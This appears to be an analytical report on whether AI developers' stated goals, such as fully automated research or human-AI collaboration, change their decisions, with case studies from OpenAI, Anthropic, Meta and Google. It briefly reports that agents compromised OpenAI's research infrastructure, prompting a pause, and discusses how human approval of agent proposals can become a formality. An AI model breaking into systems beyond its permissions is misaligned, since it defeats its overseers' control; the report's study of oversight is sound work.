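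Hiring is easier to see from outside, through job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles, but it is a poor guide to a developer's goal. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because tasks that still need people will slow down everything else. A company racing to remove people from research might therefore hire as many of them as one that wants to keep them. The new staff's work is more informative. A team that studies how researchers can catch agents' mistakes suggests a goal of collaboration more than a team that measures how many approvals the company can drop, although a company might also want the first team to improve its products.

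### Rewards and tests

The behaviour a developer rewards in training shows fairly directly what it wants, but normally only its own staff can see what is rewarded. Outsiders can test the resulting model, for example by giving it the maths project with an important detail missing and seeing whether it asks or guesses. But a model may ask because it was trained to do what paying customers like, or because of instructions in the software around it. The version that the developer's researchers use may also behave differently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers often give internal models fewer safeguards and more access, and can keep training them on the company's own code.

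Most published tests measure agents working alone. This fits a goal of full automation, but such tests are also easier to run. To compare people, agents and teams of both, a developer has to recruit skilled participants and decide in advance how people may intervene. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate such comparisons as moderately feasible and tests of agents alone as highly feasible. The lack of a published team test is therefore weak evidence that a developer isn't pursuing collaboration. Publishing one would be better evidence that it is, particularly if the teams easily did best, because that result could undermine the company's marketing of its agents.

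### Who approves a run

Full automation and collaboration differ mainly in who makes the decisions, so a developer's rules for approval are among the most useful evidence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that developers record what AI is allowed to do under each level of human review, from changing the code behind a product to starting a training run or releasing a model. Any company that gives agents access to its systems must already have made these choices. It may not want to publish the full list, which could help an attacker, but a summary would be safer.

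A company's practice can differ from its written rule, which is decoupling on a small scale. Suppose the rule requires a person to decide which training runs go ahead, and in one month a manager approves all 500 that the agents propose, spending two minutes on each. The proposals may all have been good, or the manager may not be reading them. The company could find out by adding a few seriously flawed proposals without telling the manager and counting how many the manager stops.

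Chan, Padarath and colleagues also propose a short survey when a developer signs off on major decisions, such as how to divide computing power among teams. Staff would report whether AI produced the options, whether it recommended one, and whether people adopted the recommendation with little change. Staff might play down the AI's part to protect their reputations, but repeated surveys could still show people moving from making decisions to confirming them, which a permission list would not show.

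### Costs and changes of goal

The best evidence that a stated goal changes a developer's decisions would be that the developer accepts a disadvantage its rivals don't, without publicizing it. For example, agents might be able to start the next experiment on Friday evening, but the company makes them wait until a researcher has read the results on Monday. Competition doesn't explain that delay, and if the company never mentions it in public, neither does a wish to look good.

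A company that gives something up by waiting may have reasons other than its stated goal. It might be short of chips, worried about security or following legal advice. Outsiders also seldom learn what the company gave up, because that usually appears only in internal plans and minutes.

Changes of goal offer another test, especially when a rival's goal stays the same. Suppose company A adopts collaboration as its goal, and its spending on training models to work with researchers rises from 2% to 9% of its training budget. Company B keeps its old goal, and its share rises from 2% to 6% over the same period. The difference between the two changes is

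(9 − 2) − (6 − 2) = 3 percentage points

Only these three of the seven points are evidence that the new goal mattered. The comparison assumes that both companies would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is hard to check with so few developers. It also matters whether the goal came before the change in conduct, because a company might adopt collaboration as its goal only after failing to remove people from its research.

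### What outsiders can find out

Company reports contain the most detail, but the company chooses what goes into them. It may exaggerate automation to impress investors or, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn, understate it for fear of government intervention. Outside assessors can examine internal data, although the developer may control what the assessors publish, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. They have also mostly studied speed and risk. To test whether a stated goal changed a decision, they would need to ask what else the company considered and why it chose as it did.

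Companies can face legal action for misleading investors, so a statement in a securities filing deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. But lawyers fill these filings with warnings about things that may never happen. Lawsuits can also make internal emails and minutes public, which staff wrote before any dispute began. These are excellent evidence of whether a goal was stated only for show, but they tend to come out late and cover only the issues in dispute.

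Current and former staff can describe the daily work that formal statements may hide, though each person sees only part of the company. The law protects only some employees who speak up. According to Kwon and Casper, California protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary researcher who notices that a promised review has become a formality may not qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no such protection.

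### Disclosure duties on internal use

New laws require large developers to disclose some information about the models they use themselves. California's was the first, and the legal database AGORA reproduces it in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's main requirements apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Place | What developers must disclose about internal use | Who sees it |
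|---|---|---|
| California | A framework for managing catastrophic risk, including from internal use; summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The public sees the framework; the state sees the summaries |
| New York, from January 2027 | Nearly the same, plus a registration that developers renew every two years | As in California |
| Illinois | Risk summaries, normally every three months; a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The state sees the summaries; the public sees a redacted audit report |
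| European Union | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; detailed reports on a model once it is on the market | Mainly regulators |

These duties reveal little about developers' goals. California's summaries cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could remove people from every research decision and, if it judged that this created no such risk, would not have to mention it in a summary. Developers must also review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines the word. Both states receive summaries without the underlying data and have no independent way to check them.

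An earlier version of California's bill would have made the assessments of internal models public, but a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of this requirement among the amendments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that legislators also added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and then removed it. Illinois does require audits, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must assess both compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls. An auditor could therefore find that a developer rarely follows its written approval process, but not before 2028.

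*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides of whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally, and calls it an open question. Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most such models, because it extends to systems that a company puts into service "for own use" and its research exemption is narrow. Even if the Act applies, regulators would mostly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures.

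Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either fail to cover AI R&D adequately or don't specify what developers should measure. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to put California's law into practice, Singer and colleagues (2026) list recursive self-improvement among the challenges the state has yet to address. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a federal bill in September 2026 that would override the state laws.

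### What a developer could publish in advance

A developer could make its goal much easier to test by saying beforehand what the goal will make it do. A useful statement would include:

- **Decisions.** Which choices people will make, such as which projects receive more than 1% of the computing power, and what they must read before making them.
- **Spending.** How much computing power and staff time the goal will receive, and how much the company would have spent without it.
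- **Price.** How much delay or lost performance the company will accept for the sake of the goal.
- **Limits.** What level of automation will make it slow down, add reviewers or stop.
- **Failure.** What result would show that the company has missed or abandoned the goal, and who will judge.

A company pursuing full automation could publish the same things. Its list of decisions would get shorter by stated dates, and the price it publishes might be the product revenue it gives up to run research agents.

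The clearest omission today is a limit on automation. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish measures of automation, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither has proposed a level that would trigger restrictions. Without one, a company can describe any figure as consistent with its plans.

Some of this information would help competitors, so a developer could give the sensitive parts to an auditor or a government and publish only the date and the general commitment. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend confidential reporting of this kind, including on how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems, and how they decide to give internal systems a wider role.

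California's law could make part of the statement binding. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. A developer that believes human decisions reduce catastrophic risk could list those decisions in its framework. The maximum civil penalty is only $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered by these duties. But the developer would also have to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. Outsiders would then know when the promise changed and could compare the company's decisions before and after.

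## What does the record show about goals and decisions?

A goal is easiest to check when it comes with a budget. In 2023, OpenAI promised a budget for an early attempt at automating research, and reportedly delivered much less. The newer goals came without budgets, so the evidence for those is how the companies organised their research, how they reacted to accidents and what they were willing to give up.

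### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on large amounts of computing power to do much of the remaining work. OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on the problem over those four years.

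The pledge was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI's chips in July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year. The pledge could mean 20 units every year for four years, or 20 units in total, which is five a year. Under either reading, the amount depended on what OpenAI had in July 2023. If its computing power later grew tenfold, even 20 units a year would be only 2% of the total.

In December 2023 the team published a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, the same problem that Anthropic later gave to its agents. But Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the team's planned 48, and OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's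 leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs and that its share never came close to 20%.

OpenAI may have made the pledge partly for show, since it used the same announcement to recruit researchers, who would have found a large supply of scarce chips attractive. Competition is another possible explanation, because OpenAI also needed chips for its products and its next models. Company politics may have mattered too. Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman returned within days, so the team probably lost its most powerful defender.

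Whichever of these explanations is right, the goal did not control how OpenAI divided its computing power. The evidence is fairly strong, although it comes from a manager who had just resigned and from anonymous sources. Outsiders could notice the shortfall because OpenAI had published a number, but nobody could make OpenAI meet it.

OpenAI still hopes to automate alignment research. The 2023 system was for alignment alone, while the one planned for 2028 is for deep learning as well. In its September 2026 statement, OpenAI does not reserve any share of its computing power for alignment.

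### Did OpenAI reorganise around the automated researcher?

In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (MIT Technology Review, March 2026), Heaven reported that OpenAI was refocusing its research on this goal. OpenAI called it its "North Star" for the next few years. The goal would combine the company's work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The account is reliable on what management intended because Pachocki, who sets OpenAI's long-term research goals, gave the interview.

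The record contains much less about what changed. Heaven does not report how many researchers moved, which projects ended or how much computing power the new goal received, so it is unclear whether grouping existing projects under one name changed how resources were divided or only how the work was described.

Pachocki also told Heaven that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was a very early version of the AI researcher. OpenAI sells Codex to programmers, so it would have had good reason to improve it even without announcing a research goal. Doug Downey, a scientist at the Allen Institute for AI who is not connected to OpenAI, told Heaven that many people were excited about systems for long-running research, which he thought was largely due to the success of coding agents. OpenAI may therefore have chosen its goal because agents had started to work, in which case their success would explain both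 the goal and the research.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind moved in the same direction without setting a target date. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged before February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also now uses an automated reviewer to check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they join the main code. It tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. At Google DeepMind, the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September, according to The News International.

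These figures cover only code, which is one part of research, and each company counts differently. But all three companies handed a large amount of work to AI within about a year and a half, and only one had set a date. OpenAI's reorganisation is therefore weak evidence that its goal mattered. Pachocki's account of OpenAI passing over possible gains in mathematical research is better evidence, because that choice meant giving something up. But he is the only source for it, and he does not link the choice to the 2028 date.

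Staffing could also have changed. At a conference in 2026, a reporter for The Information asked Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, whether the company was making progress towards its automated intern. Brown replied that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. The reporter concluded that human internships were likely to be scarce at OpenAI. But Brown was stating his own preference, not a hiring policy, and OpenAI was evidently still recruiting, since young researchers were queuing at its stand to talk to its recruiters.

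Pachocki's own habits in March were closer to collaboration. The Decoder reports that he used to write all his code by hand, without even autocomplete, and that AI now takes a weekend to finish experiments that once took him a week to code. He still would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing", citing the models' current ability, so he might hand over the design work once they improve.

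### What happened when OpenAI restricted its models

OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot make safe enough. It had to act on this promise in July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service that runs the isolated software environments it uses for training, and it soon restored the service with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it secured its systems and extended its monitoring.

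The pause sharply reduced the computing power going to reinforcement learning while teams rebuilt their work to fit the new restrictions. Some other research continued under stronger controls. OpenAI also kept running some experiments on models in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, but most of the computing power for these experiments went to testing the new safety and security measures.

OpenAI imposed a second limit on 7 August, when it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have cyber capabilities that its safety policy classes as critical. Researchers could then run Astra only in environments with higher security. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

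These three percentages are enough to work out how large the two groups were. Let *A* be the allocation to Astra-class models before the restriction and *B* the allocation to all others. The rise in *B* was 85% of the fall in *A*, so

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

This makes B about 2.9 times A. If the total before the restriction was 100 units, the shift looked like this:

| Models | Before the restriction | One week later |
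|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The limit cut work on the restricted models by more than half, but total work fell by only about 2%. OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their training and experiments to other models, and says staff describe finding new uses for the computing power. It concludes that computing power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when a company introduces new controls. A company could therefore keep a promise to restrict its most dangerous model while doing almost as much research as before.

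The calculation covers only one week and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, and it counts GPUs rather than results. Researchers had presumably been using Astra because it suited their experiments best, so moving to another model could have reduced their progress by more than 2%.

Almost any developer would have shut down a system that its own agents had broken into, so the July pause is weak evidence of OpenAI's goals. The August restriction is moderate evidence that OpenAI's safety rules affect how it handles a particular model, because OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence and under a policy it had already published. But the rules did not keep Astra from customers for long. Kahn notes that OpenAI began releasing Astra, the first model it had rated a critical cybersecurity risk, about a month later, in early September.

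The restrictions do not seem to have affected the goal of automating research. OpenAI confirmed its March 2028 date in the same statement that described the pause. The company also did not use the pause to give people a larger role in the research, since the new controls governed where and how models could run.

### Anthropic's delay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of goal, about the speed of AI research. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. This goal did not specify whether people or AI should do the research.

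On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. The largest was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

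Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also transferring more than 100 technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in earlier months. It has limited internal use of one frontier model until it has done more tests, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

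The last step applies directly to automated research. Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants governments to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an expert agency could extend substantially.

### How much difference will it make?

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of the six-week pretraining delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the delay, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. A training run that starts in January can use every improvement its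 researchers have found since November, so it should produce a better model than an earlier run would have. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The table shows both sets of estimates.

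| Waiting period | Full automation of AI R&D | Automation of nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90 days, as Amodei recommends for law | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

All of these estimates assume that developers keep the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The estimates are medians of very wide ranges. Both analyses use the same model, so their similar results do not confirm each other.

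Gould and Bostock write that research would continue during each wait with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. They point out that Amodei had hoped for much more time. He argued in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the 60-day wait would provide only about four months. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's original proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

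These objections concern whether Anthropic has made the world safer. A decision can have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives and still be one the company would not have made without its goal. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead, for example, would lose half of it if it lost the full six weeks. The same research that shrinks the effect on safety also shrinks this loss, but according to Amodei a good part of it remains.

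### Why did Anthropic do it?

Competition does not explain the delay well. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement that Clark reproduced, 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had earlier said that it expected to slow down if it could verify that its rivals had too, but in November it delayed without that condition.

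Critics have suggested other motives. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader benefits if all its rivals agree to slow down, because it keeps its lead. But this motive explains Amodei's essay better than the delay, because a company that slows down alone loses part of its lead.

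It is harder to rule out that Anthropic announced the delay for show. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record $81 billion, so Anthropic already had the money when it announced the delay. The Straits Times reported that its shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors do not seem to have been alarmed.

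Outsiders also cannot see when Anthropic would otherwise have started pretraining. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. The reader had no evidence for this. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The staff transfers also make a fake pause less likely, because more than 100 people would know whether they had really changed jobs.

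Publicising its sacrifices is part of Anthropic's strategy, although publicity is normally a reason to discount a sacrifice. Amodei wants other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins because of such a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. A company that sincerely wanted to be copied would therefore publicise its sacrifices as much as one that wanted to look good.

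Anthropic's record before November does not settle the matter. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't.

The delay is still the best evidence that a stated goal changed a developer's decision. The company stated the goal before it made the decision, no accident forced it to act, and the delay put it at a disadvantage that its rivals did not have to accept. Anthropic had also kept a promise from the September essay by giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

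The waiting period is weaker evidence. If safety tests on a new model already take ten days before researchers can use it, a 14-day rule adds only four days. The 14-day wait is also less than a quarter of the legal minimum Amodei wants, a gap The Straits Times attributes to pressure to keep pace with rivals. So the goal may explain why Anthropic adopted a wait, but not why the wait is so short.

### Meta's researchers and Google's promise

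Weston and Foerster's proposal clearly influenced the work of its supporters at Meta, since Li and colleagues cite co-improvement as a reason for their experiments. Those experiments measure what human advice adds, which we would expect from the goal of co-improvement but not from competition. It is less clear whether the proposal changed anything at Meta beyond its supporters' work.

But researchers at a company's fundamental research laboratory can often choose subjects that its product teams would not. Four of the paper's 14 authors, including all three joint first authors, also belong to universities. The team trained Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to collaborate, rather than Meta's own Muse Spark. If Meta trained Muse Spark in this way and accepted a lower score on something else as a result, that would be much better evidence that it had adopted the goal.

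Some of the work would be equally useful to a developer that wanted full automation. Li and colleagues suggest using AutoBenchmark to track how well agents can create benchmarks, alone or with people. Companies could use the same results to measure how much their researchers still contribute or to estimate how soon they can do without them. The paper is good evidence that co-improvement guides one research team, but it cannot show how Meta's management divides computing power and staff.

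Google's promise of human oversight dates from late November and is too recent to test. The News International's account mentions no new procedure. Google's figures on code end in September, so they can't reflect any effect of the promise.

People were already guiding most code changes before Google made its promise, but perhaps only because the agents would have failed without help, which gives every developer a reason to keep people involved. The promise can be tested once agents can complete most changes unaided. If Google still requires an engineer to understand and approve the important changes then, and accepts the delay, the promise will have changed what Google does.

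Google has shown no sign of slowing down in the meantime. It released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and its parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. This does not contradict the promise, which was about supervision rather than speed.

### Do developers with different goals behave differently?

The table compares the cases. Its last column rates the evidence that the stated goal changed a decision.

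| Case | Stated goal | What the developer did | Main rival explanation | Evidence that the goal mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023–2024 | Automated alignment researcher within four years, with 20% of computing power | Reportedly gave the team far less; dissolved it after ten months | Display, or a later change of priorities | Fairly strong evidence that it did not control computing power |
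| OpenAI, 2025–2026 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Refocused its research; made mathematics less of a priority | Competition over coding agents | Weak for the reorganisation, somewhat better for mathematics |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Slow or stop when a system is not safe enough | Paused some training for two weeks, then restricted Astra | Any developer would secure its systems after a break-in | Moderate for one model, weak for the total amount of research |
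| Anthropic, November 2026 | Slow the growth of capabilities | Delayed pretraining, moved staff and adopted a 14-day wait | Display | Fairly strong for the delay, weaker for the wait |
| Meta's FAIR, 2025–2026 | Co-improvement | Studied and trained collaboration | Researchers free to choose their subject | Strong for one team, none for the company |
| Google DeepMind, November 2026 | Lasting human oversight | People guide most code changes | Agents still need help | Too early to judge |

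The three leading companies state different goals but give AI similar amounts of work. All three let AI write most of their code while people choose the direction. Competition and better agents explain this similarity more simply than the companies' goals do. If the goals affect delegation, the effect is too small to see in figures that each company calculates in its own way.

The three companies differ more in what makes them slow down. Anthropic delayed a model without an incident prompting it, two months after calling for a slower pace. OpenAI's chief scientist had also called for slowdowns, but the company paused after a break-in and later imposed a restriction after a warning from its tests. Google released models at a steady rate. The more strongly a company's leaders had spoken about pace, the more readily it slowed down, as one would expect if such statements mattered. However, three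 companies over five months are a small sample, and Anthropic may have found it easier to slow down because it was ahead.

None of the three gave anything up to keep people in the research. When OpenAI restricted a model, its researchers turned to other models. Anthropic's 14-day wait comes closest, since it keeps the newest AI out of capabilities research. But the previous model can continue the work during those two weeks, and the rule doesn't require that people take back any of it. A company that wanted lasting collaboration could, for example, use the two weeks to have its researchers choose the next experiments themselves before they see what the new model proposes.
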